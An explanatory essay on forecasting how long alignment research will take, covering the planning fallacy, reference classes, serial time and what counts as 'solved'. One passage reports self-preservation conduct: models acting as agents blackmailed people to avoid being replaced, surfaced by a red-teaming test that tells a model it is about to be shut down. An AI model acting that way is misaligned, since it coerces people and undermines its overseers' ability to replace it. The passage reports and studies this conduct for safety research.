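# Estimating how long alignment research will take: inside view, outside view and the planning fallacy

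## Two ways to estimate how long a project will take

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, reliably do what their developers and users intend. Nobody knows how long it will take, but anyone planning it has to estimate, and there are two standard ways to do so. Planners can base the estimate on the project's own steps, plan and progress so far, which psychologists call the inside view. Or they can set those details aside and look at how similar projects turned out, which is the outside view. For large projects the two estimates can differ by years, and the inside view usually gives the shorter one.

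The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the distinction with Amos Tversky, explained it with a project of his own. In 1976 he led a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalled that the team had met every Friday afternoon for about a year and had produced an outline, a couple of chapters and some sample lessons. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand the ministry a finished draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months, according to the earlier account in Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), quoted in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*.

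Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, whether he could think of other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and how long they had needed from this same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. Of the rest, he could recall none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He ranked the present team slightly below average. Fox had known about these teams when he wrote his own estimate, but he hadn't connected them with his forecast, and his estimate had agreed with everyone else's. The team carried on and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

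The written answers were inside-view estimates. The members knew how many chapters they planned and how long two of them had taken, and they extended that pace, with the more cautious members adding a few months. They had no way to foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed. An unforeseen setback of this kind is a negative surprise. Fox's answer was an outside view. The teams he remembered made up the reference class, the set of past projects to compare with the current one. The base rate is the distribution of outcomes in that class, including the share of projects never finished. The overrun ratio is the actual duration divided by the predicted one. The project took eight years, which gives a ratio of 4 for the team's typical guess of two years and 3.2 for the most cautious guess.

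Unfinished projects affect a base rate more than they might seem to. If 40 teams in 100 never finish and the other 60 finish at a steady rate between seven and ten years, the fiftieth team finishes after about nine and a half years. A team therefore has an even chance of being done only after that long.

Kahneman called the match between Fox's range and the eight years a fluke, and refused to count it as evidence for the outside view. That seems right, because the range came from Fox's memory of several teams and was tested only once. Kahneman defended the method on the general grounds that a well-chosen reference class at least gives a planner a rough idea of how long a project will take.

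The ideas first appeared a year after that meeting, in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report that Kahneman and Tversky (1977) wrote for the US Defense Department's research agency. They distinguished two kinds of information. Someone predicting the sales of a new novel has singular information about its author, style and plot, and may also have distributional information about how novels of that type sell. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is sparse and unreliable. One result is the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than it does, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. Their first examples were scientists and writers. Another was a building, which finishes on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be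 substantial, and people are poor at combining these chances intuitively. The report also proposed a five-step procedure for using the record of similar cases to correct an expert's guess.

Kahneman and Tversky saw an advantage in predicting overruns instead of raw quantities. Development projects in different technologies may differ widely in absolute cost, but how far they overshoot their plans depends on how realistic the planners are, a factor common to many fields. The overrun ratio is useful for durations for the same reason.

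The planning fallacy has many exceptions. In *Time Predictions*, a book based on a systematic review, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) found no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate time across all the tasks studied. In software development, people often overestimated how long small tasks would take. Projects of at least 100 work hours did tend to overrun, but the median overrun was about 20%, a ratio of 1.2, so the curriculum team's ratio of 4 is not a good rule of thumb.

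LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* notes that "outside view" has also acquired looser meanings. The original meaning, an estimate based on a class of roughly similar past cases, is the useful one for durations.

### Forecasts, targets and understatement

An estimated completion date can be too early for reasons that have little to do with the planning fallacy, and the right correction depends on the reason.

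The planning fallacy is different from general optimism. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, describe people who are pessimistic about their past record but optimistic about their current task. For example, an academic takes a stuffed briefcase home on Friday and expects to finish everything in it, despite knowing that no previous weekend got past the first job or two. Students in their classroom survey said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that optimism as a personality trait is at most weakly related to overoptimistic time predictions, so giving the estimate to the most pessimistic member of the team probably won't fix the problem.

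Some low estimates are dishonest. In *Delusions of Success*, a comment on an article by Lovallo and Kahneman, Flyvbjerg (2013) praised their account of the planning fallacy but objected that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. The standard example is the Sydney Opera House. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009), the premier of New South Wales publicized a budget of 7 million Australian dollars to win approval, then hurried construction along so that no successor could stop it. The building opened in 1973, ten years late, at a cost of 102 million, almost fifteen times the published budget. The architect's son, who was not a neutral witness, later put the published budget at an eighth of the real one. If he was right, politics accounts for a factor of eight in the overrun,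 and honest error for a factor of a little under two. Taking the published budget as sincere would then greatly exaggerate how badly builders estimate.

To tell honest error from deception, Flyvbjerg and colleagues consider whether forecasters have a reason to be accurate and whether they get frequent, clear feedback. Weather forecasters have both. Founders who own most of their company have little reason to deceive anyone, but they get little practice; a third of entrepreneurs consider success certain, and over 80% of such ventures fail. Computer-game companies get plenty of practice but still announce release dates that they miss, in order to pre-empt competitors' sales. Incentives also seem to explain a difference between rail and road forecasts. Rail projects typically compete with one another for grants, while road money tends to come in blocks. In a study of 234 rail and road projects,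 "deliberately slanted forecasts" were among the stated main causes of inaccuracy for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

By this test, an alignment researcher who writes down a private estimate resembles the founder, because the researcher has nobody to fool and gets very little feedback. The same researcher is closer to the rail promoter when applying for a grant.

It is unclear how much of the general problem is due to lying. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a survey in which 66% of information technology professionals admitted having lied in connection with cost or time predictions, but they consider the claim that deception is the main cause poorly documented for time predictions. They suggest comparing early figures with later ones. A report on 31 large Norwegian road projects found no cost overrun on average against the budgets at project start, but a 53% overrun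 against the earlier figures that parliament had used to decide whether to build. That pattern fits deception, but honest ignorance at an early stage could also produce it.

A target is a date that someone sets to influence the work, whether or not anyone expects to meet it. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that predicting how long a project will take can change how long it takes. In one study of software teams, productivity rose when clients negotiated the teams' own time estimates down by up to 20%, and tended to fall when they pushed further. Quality can suffer too. In an experiment by Jørgensen, programmers made more errors when they worked to an estimate 40% below what their previous work suggested. A manager may therefore have good reason to set a target somewhat earlier than the date she expects, though that target is still a bad forecast.

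Even sincere forecasters often mean different things by an estimate. Jørgensen asked software developers who had just estimated the same task what they meant by their figures. 37% meant the time it would take with no unexpected problems, 27% the most likely time, 9% a time very likely to be enough, and 5% a time they had an even chance of meeting. The remaining 22% did not know.

Choosing among estimates adds a further distortion. Suppose ten painters bid on a house and each is as likely to guess high as low. An owner who picks a cheap bid will tend to pick a painter who guessed low, and will conclude that painters are optimists. Low bids can also reflect ignorance. When 35 software companies bid on one project, the 17 that had taken part in a preliminary study bid 70% more on average than the rest. Yet in another trial with seven companies, the one with by far the lowest time estimate, 18%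 of the median, was the most competent and finished on time. Research plans are probably selected in a similar way, since funders and recruits are drawn to those that promise results soon.

How a reader should correct a published date depends on what kind of date it is. If it is a sincere inside-view forecast, the reader can correct it using the record of overruns in similar forecasts. If it is a target, that record is of little use, and it is better to find out what the team privately expects. If the date helped to win money or approval, a correction based on honest forecasts is probably too small. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has made his own dates unusually easy to classify by giving both an eight-year inside-view estimate and a slower outside-view figure for his plan.

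### Why the length of alignment research matters

Developers train modern AI systems on data and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Training can produce a system that does what developers want in the situations they checked and something else elsewhere. Alignment researchers look for training methods that prevent this and for tests that would reveal it. Some study the computations inside trained models, a field called interpretability, and others work on theory, such as what it means for a system to have a goal. The problem is hardest for systems more capable than people, because people may be unable to check such a system's work directly.

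Most research can finish late without serious harm, but alignment research may have a deadline that the researchers do not control, because they may have to finish before AI reaches a certain capability. Suppose this point is eight years away, and a group must choose between a thorough approach that it expects to take six years and a cruder one that it expects to take three. Both fit on these estimates, but with an overrun ratio of 1.5 the thorough approach takes nine years and finishes too late, while the cruder one takes four and a half. A group that trusted its first estimates and chose the thorough approach might discover the mistake too late to switch. Hiring may not help either, since part of the work is serial time, meaning calendar time that more people cannot shorten because each step needs the result of the one before. An estimate that is too long also does harm if it leads the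 group to drop an approach that would have worked.

Does correcting a gut estimate make it more accurate, in research generally and in alignment in particular? Here, a naive estimate is an uncorrected inside-view estimate, and a corrected estimate is one that somebody has adjusted using outside-view information. A correction can remove bias without improving accuracy much. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that if one prediction is 10% too high and another is 10% too low, the average bias is zero but the average error is still 10%. Multiplying every estimate by 1.5 might make a set of forecasts right on average but leave most of them nearly as far off as before.

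Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some prediction problems are essentially unique, with little or no relevant data on how similar cases turned out, and gave the example of predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. Alignment looks more like that than like writing a textbook. They also said that nobody had systematically evaluated their corrective procedures. Four decades later, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen described software professionals who adjust their gut estimates for their usual error, one of them raising 40 hours to 60, and wrote that research had yet to evaluate the accuracy of this strategy.

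## Deciding what counts as finished, and in what units

The curriculum team was predicting the day it would hand a finished draft to the ministry, but alignment research has no comparable endpoint. Two researchers who both say "ten years" may have quite different achievements in mind, and ten years later nobody could settle which of them had been right. Forecasters need to fix an endpoint and a unit before they can estimate how long the research will take, or score the estimate afterwards.

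### What would count as solving alignment

A fairly early endpoint is agreement on a set of questions and tools. In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth wrote that alignment researchers did not yet know what to ask or which approximations to trust, and he expected the field to get past that stage in about five years. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he thought this change was starting, because theorists and people who study trained networks seemed to be converging on the problem of how the concepts inside a network correspond to things in the world. But agreement is hard to date, since one researcher could have workable tools years before others adopt them. Wentworth had hedged in 2021 that he would at least have such tools himself, and that it was less clear whether anyone else would adopt them.

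If a technique only has to work on current models, the job can take months. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, describes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) how his colleagues measure progress. An AI agent tries to lure a model into misbehaving, for example by telling it that it is about to be shut down, and another model grades the result. By this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025. Harmful conduct by models acting as agents, such as blackmailing people to avoid being replaced, fell to almost nothing after the team added training material aimed at it. This endpoint also moves, because each new model has to pass.

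It is much harder to find a method that people have good reason to trust on superintelligent systems, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. Leike considers this problem unsolved because his team's methods depend on people being able to read and understand what a model produces. His colleague Evan Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in a post titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The two statements are consistent because they are about different endpoints.

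People disagree about what "solved" means even for superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent agents and can safely use their main beneficial abilities, without having lost control of AI. He counts never building such agents as avoiding the problem rather than solving it. His definition doesn't require that developers be able to build the most powerful AI possible safely, compete safely with reckless rivals, or stay safe permanently. A developer could meet it while someone else's rogue system was already loose. An estimate of the time needed for permanent safety should therefore be longer than one based on his definition.

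The easiest endpoint to score is a developer's announcement. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, and forecasters can predict whether it will announce success in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*. But a company might announce success too early, or solve the problem and say nothing. OpenAI partly dealt with this in a footnote, which says that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it is solved. A survey could test that, and Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) is a forecasting question about how many experts in such a survey will consider alignment techniques sufficient. Somebody would still have to decide what percentage is enough.

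Leike, who co-led OpenAI's effort before he joined Anthropic, now describes a nearer goal. He wants a model that is as good at alignment research as his team, and that the team trusts more than itself to do the work well. Reaching that goal might quickly lead to an aligned superintelligence, or the two might be years apart.

Wentworth's figures show how much the choice can matter even for one person working on one plan. In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

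| Endpoint | Wentworth's estimate |
|---|---|
| A makeshift scheme built from the best understanding available | Under 12 months by gut feeling; 18–24 months with an allowance for the planning fallacy and some iteration |
| The core concepts of his theory of agents | About 3 years, inside view |
| A workable set of questions and tools | About 5 years |
| The whole plan, including getting the theory to work in practice | 8 years, inside view; with corrections, better than even odds of finishing before AGI, which he expected in 10–15 years |

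The shortest figure is under a year and the longest single figure is eight years. Wentworth's 18–24 months refers to what he would do if time ran out, not to "solving alignment". The corrected figure for the whole plan is the probability of finishing before AGI arrives, rather than a duration, so it would change if AGI came sooner, even if the research went exactly as he expected.

### Calendar years, person-years and serial time

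Calendar years measure elapsed time. A person-year is one person's work for a year, so ten people working for three years put in 30 person-years. Totals in person-years are useful for comparing alignment with the steam engine or the Apollo programme, but they can be converted into a completion date only if the work can be divided among the people available. The time needed for work that can't be divided is called serial time.

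Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the difference with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four parts, each of which takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it.

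If the four long parts can run side by side, ten researchers need 100 years, twenty need 50 and forty need 25. With forty, four researchers spend the whole time on the long parts and the other 36 supply the remaining 900 person-years. Hiring more than forty doesn't shorten the project, so four hundred researchers also need 25 years. With *N* researchers, for any *N* of at least four, the project takes 1,000/*N* years or 25 years, whichever is longer.

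Soares used the model to criticize researchers who speed up AI in exchange for some progress on alignment. If AGI is 26 years away, the long parts only just fit, so bringing it forward by two years is fatal even if the same work completes all 900 of the divisible person-years. In a more realistic version that allows for wasted effort, it takes 1,800 people ten years to do the divisible part, because only a tenth of them are doing the job correctly, and only half the time. That is 18,000 person-years of paid work for 900 of useful research, so anyone estimating in person-years should say which they mean.

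The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the 25 years. Soares expects long serial stretches because some of the work is finding the right concepts. He thinks that, in the worst case, a new generation has to grow up with a half-right theory before anyone can see past it. Wentworth's experience was similar on a much smaller scale. He reported that running a computational experiment and exploring the results took him a couple of weeks at most, far less than a round of theory, so he spent most of his time stuck on theory.

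A reader of Soares's post made the best objection, pointing out that all of his examples were mathematical or theoretical, and that such work is almost uniquely serial. Engineering is much easier to divide among people, as the speed of wartime technological progress suggests. Much current alignment work is closer to engineering. Hundreds of people can test models, build training data and read transcripts at once, and Leike's results from 2025 came from this kind of work. Another reader replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. On this view, a large workforce becomes useful after somebody has worked out how to solve the problem.

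Both can be right because they refer to different endpoints. The work of making current models behave better seems easy to divide among many researchers. Knowing that a method will hold for a superintelligence may require new ideas. If so, the share of work that must be done in sequence, which nobody has measured, could be large.

Extra people and chips can speed up empirical work only so far, too. Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams may do the same work, and a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Experiments also have what he calls serial depth. A training run consists partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs at once without making each run shorter. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double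 a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A planner who expects to hire should therefore estimate the longest chain of dependent steps separately and treat its length as the minimum time the project will take.

### Difficulty as a ratio of times

Some people state the difficulty of alignment as a ratio instead of a number of years. They take the time humanity would need to build AGI if it waited until it was more than 95% confident that the system was safe, and divide it by the time humanity will need on its current course. A ratio of 1 means that safety adds no time. Carlsmith uses the common term "alignment tax" for the extra time and other resources that safety requires, and the ratio measures only the time.

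By one commentator's rough reading, machine learning researchers who dismiss the problem imply a ratio of about 1, the leading AI companies imply about 1.1 to 1.5, and many people at MIRI think it is probably 2 or more, with a real chance of much more. The commentator inferred these figures from what each camp has said about the problem, so they shouldn't be treated as forecasts that can be scored later. If AGI is ten years away, the companies' range would add one to five years, and a ratio of 2 would add ten.

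The ratio is seriously flawed as a measure of difficulty because it depends on how fast AI is advancing. Suppose alignment needs 25 years of serial work, as in Soares's model, and the remaining work can be done during those years. If AGI is 20 years away, the ratio is 1.25, which sounds manageable. If AGI is five years away, the ratio is 5, although alignment is no harder. The ratio stays constant only if whatever speeds up AI speeds up alignment by the same factor. Anyone using an old ratio should convert it back into years, using the AGI date its author assumed.

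### Whether more years would be enough

All of these measures assume that researchers would solve alignment if they had long enough. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think humanity would probably manage with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on a wrong answer if it had three hundred years and no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter.

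One argument is that scientists usually reach the truth by first being wrong and then meeting evidence they cannot ignore. Astronomers believed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, and gave up the idea only after Galileo's telescope showed moons circling Jupiter. With superintelligence, the evidence against a favourite theory would be an AI that kills everyone, leaving nobody to correct the theory. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that actually work. In his view, the work itself isn't long, but researchers lack a way to find out which ideas are right. If he is correct, the number to estimate is the chance that the first attempt works, and the years of preparation are only one influence on that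 chance.

The figure of three hundred years is an intuition, and the astronomical example doesn't quite support it. Galileo's evidence was decisive, but it was also safe to collect. Better instruments and experiments on weaker systems could provide similar evidence for alignment.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made that reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but expected them to learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another researcher, goes further in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). He thinks developers can fail many times and still be fine, because no single model would suddenly be able to overpower everybody. He expects this because new models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far been only somewhat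 better than the last ones.

Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied people can learn from weaker systems. In the discussion of his *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), one of them argued that critics should ask whether researchers can learn enough beforehand, but keep asking whether they can learn anything. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* added that gradual progress does not help by itself, because however smoothly AI improves, at some point a method that worked when failure was survivable has to work when it isn't. The two sides still disagree about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will carry over, and nobody has a good estimate.

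Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said in June 2026 that the leading companies' methods could work, but that all the evidence for them came from models that were still below human level in important respects. Beyond that level, people can't reliably tell good work from bad, and models increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors. Irving had already seen good behaviour fail to carry over to a new task. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot trained mostly to answer factual questions, which was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When the team trained it to write poetry as well, it still gave inoffensive answers to factual questions but readily wrote racist poems.

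The Sparrow team could notice the problem and retrain the model. Forecasters shouldn't assume that option for superintelligence, so they need to estimate both how long the preparation will take and how likely the result is to work the first time. Without the second estimate, "eight years" could mean the time needed to find a method that will almost certainly work, or only the time needed to find the best available method, which could well fail.

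### A checklist for reading an estimate

- Endpoint: what event would show that the work is finished, and who decides whether it has happened? Wentworth's eight years cover both his theory and getting it to work in practice, and the theory alone accounts for about three of them.
- Units: are these calendar years or person-years, and how much of the work is serial? If the figure is a ratio, what date for AGI does it assume?
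- Median or mean: suppose the project is equally likely to take 6, 8, 10, 16 or 40 years. The median is 10 years and the mean is 16, because one very long outcome pulls the mean up. Wentworth did not specify which he meant by eight.
- Conditional on success or not: a chance of never finishing raises the median, as it did for the curriculum teams, and it also leaves no finite mean. Someone who quotes a mean must therefore be leaving the failures out.
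- Assumed staffing: how many people are working, from what date, and how much of their time goes to this project? Wentworth spent less of 2022 on research than he had planned, because he said yes to nearly every conference and workshop in the first half of the year and also trained new researchers.

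## Making the inside-view estimate, and why it usually comes out short

People who use a project's own details to estimate how long it will take usually either extrapolate from how fast the work seems to be going or split the remaining work into stages, estimate each one and add up the results.

Extrapolation uses the time spent so far and the share of the work finished. A researcher who has finished a fifth of the work in two years will need eight more at the same pace. The answer is very sensitive to the share, so if she has really finished only a tenth, she will need 18 more years. The method is informative when somebody can count the finished and unfinished work and the two are alike, as when a group has read 2,000 of 10,000 transcripts. In theoretical research, the share is usually just a feeling. Even a count can mislead, as it did the curriculum team.

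To estimate a project's length by adding up its stages, planners need a complete list of stages and a duration for each. They can do this before work begins, and the estimate is most informative when the team has done every kind of stage before. In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, the programmer Erik Bernhardsson (2019) compared this method with a gut estimate based on how nervous he felt about unexpected risks. He found the gut estimate far more accurate for projects longer than a few weeks. This is one person's impression, but there is a mathematical reason to take it seriously.

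### What students predicted, and what they had in mind

The best-known experiments on the planning fallacy used students. Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked each for three dates: a best guess, one if everything went as well as possible, and one if everything went as badly as possible. The 33 who submitted within two semesters took 55.5 days on average.

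| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished by then | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 11% | 28.2 days |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 30% | 22.6 days |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 49% | 23.2 days |

The best guesses have an overrun ratio of about 1.6, excluding the four students who had still not finished. Just over half the students missed even their worst-case date. The worst-case forecasts were much less biased than the best guesses, but no more accurate on average, because some were far too long. Students with longer best guesses generally took longer (the correlation was 0.77), so the guesses put the students in roughly the right order, even though the dates were too early.

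In a second study, 104 students each named a school project and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. They expected the school projects to take 5.8 days but reported taking 10.7, and expected the other tasks to take 5.0 days but reported taking 9.2. They had been 74% sure of meeting their forecasts for the school projects but met 37% of them, and 70% sure for the other tasks but met 43%. The researchers had told some of the students that they would check the forecasts, but this made no difference, so the students were probably not just trying to look efficient. The literature review in *Backward planning* cites similar underestimates for a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

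Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to say their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of the thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about the students' own past projects, nearly always ones that had gone well. Students who mentioned the past did not predict noticeably better, but too few mentioned it for the study to have had much chance of detecting a benefit.

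The researchers therefore tried to get people to base their predictions on past experience. They gave 123 students one or two weeks to work through a computer tutorial. A control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Before predicting, a second group recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, with instructions to keep this in mind. They still underestimated, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible account of how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished by the predicted time, compared with 29% of the control group.

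That removed the bias without making the forecasts more accurate. The average error was 1.9 days in the third group and 1.8 in the control group, because the third group's forecasts were now sometimes too early and sometimes too late. The students hadn't simply copied their records. They remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, and predicting the same again would have been far too pessimistic.

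The tutorial took only about an hour, and the students spent nearly all of the seven days on other things. They had misjudged when they would get round to the work rather than how long it would take. An estimate for a research project can go wrong in both ways. Wentworth lost much of 2022 to conferences and training, a delay like the students'. A researcher who finds that a theorem is harder than it looked has misjudged how long the work takes, and experiments like this one reveal little about that kind of error.

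### Why a gloomier story doesn't help

The tutorial study didn't show whether the third group benefited from its records or merely from writing a gloomier story. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tested the effect of the story alone. They asked 81 students to describe how they would finish an assignment. Some wrote a best case, some a worst case, and some described how they expected it to go. Independent raters scored the stories for optimism on a ten-point scale. The plain descriptions averaged 7.4, much closer to the best cases (8.5) than to the worst cases (2.7).

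All the students then predicted when they would really finish, and the kind of story made no significant difference to their predictions. Students who had just imagined losing their data to a computer crash were as hopeful as everyone else. Two thirds of the students finished later than they predicted. A fifth missed the deadline, although none had expected to.

In another experiment, students each wrote three different stories, and their final forecasts followed the first, which was the most optimistic. Forecasts based on the second or third story would have been less biased. Students who wrote a worst case before a best case also ignored the worst case, so the order of the stories doesn't explain the result.

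People can apparently regard a setback as quite likely and still not allow for it in their own forecast. Newby-Clark and colleagues tested whether people reject worst cases because they find them implausible. They had 98 students write stories about filing their tax returns, and specified whether each story should be optimistic or pessimistic and whether it should be plausible. Students who wrote a plausible optimistic story expected to file earlier than those who wrote an implausible one, but plausibility made no difference for the pessimistic stories.

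Later research supports part of this. Sjåstad and Van Bavel (2023) asked 2,900 Americans for realistic, best-case and worst-case predictions about health during the COVID-19 pandemic, romantic relationships and a presidential election. The realistic predictions were much closer to the best case than to the worst, and in one experiment they were practically identical to the best case. These results suggest that the habit is quite general, though none of the predictions were about how long something would take.

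One proposed remedy, thinking about what could go wrong, has done worse. Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that students overcame the planning fallacy by listing reasons why they might do badly in a coming exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues tried to replicate this and failed, as they reported in a 2018 conference poster, *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*. Listing what could go wrong may therefore not improve a planner's estimate.

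### Asking somebody else

Other people do take a person's setbacks seriously, sometimes too seriously. Buehler and colleagues gave each of 123 new students the deadline and forecast of a student from the tutorial control group, along with that student's thoughts about the task, memories of past assignments, or both. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the original students had predicted 5.5 and taken 6.8. The observers mentioned past performance far more often than the students had and were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. But they overestimated the time by slightly more than the students had underestimated it, and their average error was no smaller.

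In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises planners to ask an experienced outsider how long similar projects took, and to accept the answer however long it sounds. The tutorial study shows that a late prediction can be as wrong as an early one, but it isn't a fair test of his advice, because the observers had no experience of the task and knew at most one person's record.

Observers are also easily swayed by the story they read. When Newby-Clark and colleagues passed the tax stories to another 98 students, those who read an optimistic one predicted that its writer would file about 20 days before the deadline, but the writers filed 11 days before it. Those who read a pessimistic one predicted 6 days, and the writers managed 13. The stories influenced the readers even though they knew that the experimenters had told each writer which kind to write. Someone judging a research plan from its author's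 account of how the work will go could easily make the same mistake.

### Listing the parts of a task

Psychologists call it unpacking when someone lists the parts of a task before estimating how long the whole will take. In 2004 Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how many days they needed to finish their Christmas shopping. People who first listed everyone they had to buy for gave longer estimates. The apparent explanation was that the list reminded them of work they would otherwise have forgotten.

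But the effect depends on what is on the list. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 students how long they would need to format a plain dictionary entry to match a printed one. Mentioning a quick part of the job (adding italics and boldface) made the estimates shorter. Mentioning a slow part (inserting phonetic symbols) produced longer estimates than mentioning the quick part, but not reliably longer than mentioning no parts.

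The position of the mentioned component matters too. In a second study, students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date. Those whose instructions mentioned taking off their jogging clothes, the first step, gave longer estimates than those whose instructions mentioned putting on their chosen clothes, near the end. The gap between the groups was much larger than the four minutes or so that students estimated for undressing. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people imagine whatever comes after the component in more detail than whatever comes before it. Mentioning components that people would have thought of anyway had no effect.

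Yudkowsky's essay also describes a Christmas shopping experiment with the opposite result, in which people who made detailed plans predicted that they would finish earlier. This may be because a list of recipients shows how much there is to do, while a plan of where and when to shop describes everything getting done. If so, a research planner should list the results the project needs before writing a schedule.

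More recent evidence is thin and not encouraging. In *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, Huang (2021) had online workers unpack a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. Stephan Carney reported in a 2023 conference poster that unpacking lengthens estimates only when people see the uncertainty as a matter of chance. He had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were more accurate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen are more positive about checklists, which remind people of components that experience has shown to matter, but such a checklist is harder to write for a new theory than for a kitchen renovation.

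### Attention, motivation and memory

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people concentrate on the plan and neglect the record. The think-aloud results fit this well. But neglect can't be the whole explanation, because the students who recalled their record just before predicting were still too optimistic. People also find reasons to dismiss the record when they do look at it. Students in Buehler's studies gave causes for their own late assignments that were more temporary and more specific to the occasion than those they gave for a friend's.

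People may give their own bad scenarios little weight because they want to finish early and believe they can get round obstacles. Newby-Clark and colleagues concluded this from the tax stories, which changed the readers' forecasts but not the writers'. The writers also knew more about their own affairs, though, which could explain the difference. Other evidence for motivation is that people who expect a tax refund, and so want to file soon, make more optimistic forecasts than people who don't expect one.

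A third account is that people do consult the past but remember it as shorter than it was. Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed this in 2005, and in a reply to critics that year they wrote that memory bias coexists with the planning fallacy rather than replacing it. In *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (2007), Roy and Christenfeld found that people made similar errors about past and future durations, and that experience with a task changed both in the same way. *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, by Roy, Christenfeld and Jones, compared people doing a task with people watching it, and also traced the bias to memory rather than to involvement in the task.

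If faulty memory causes underestimates, people should overestimate short tasks, because they tend to remember short durations as longer than they were. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, examined tasks of 1 to 15 minutes. People overestimated tasks under about two minutes and underestimated longer ones, both in memory and in prediction. The estimate for a plan made up of many tiny tasks could therefore be too long, but few research plans are like that.

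A simple way to counter memory bias is to tell people how long a task actually took them or others. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) reports three experiments in which this feedback made people's predictions more accurate, not just less biased, although feedback has not helped in every later experiment. A research group can get some of this benefit by keeping a dated log of its forecasts and results instead of relying on memory.

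Roy and Christenfeld also found that the underestimation disappeared when a task was new to people, presumably because they had no faulty memory to draw on. But their tasks took minutes and had obvious steps, so it would be risky to assume the same holds for alignment research because it is new to everyone. The honours thesis was the students' first and the curriculum was new to Kahneman's team, yet both projects ran late.

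### How honest estimates add up to a late project

A plan can run late without any psychological bias, because durations are usually skewed. A stage that should take three years can't finish more than three years early, but it can finish seven years late. A common model is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the median duration is *m*, the mean is *m* × e^(σ²/2), which is always above the median.

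Suppose a project has two consecutive stages with medians of three and five years, much like the split in Wentworth's plan, and let σ be 0.8 for both, for illustration. The three-year stage then has about a two-in-three chance of taking between 1.3 and 6.7 years. Each stage's mean is its median multiplied by e^(0.32), or about 1.38, so the means are 4.1 and 6.9 years. The medians add up to 8 years, but the mean total is 11.

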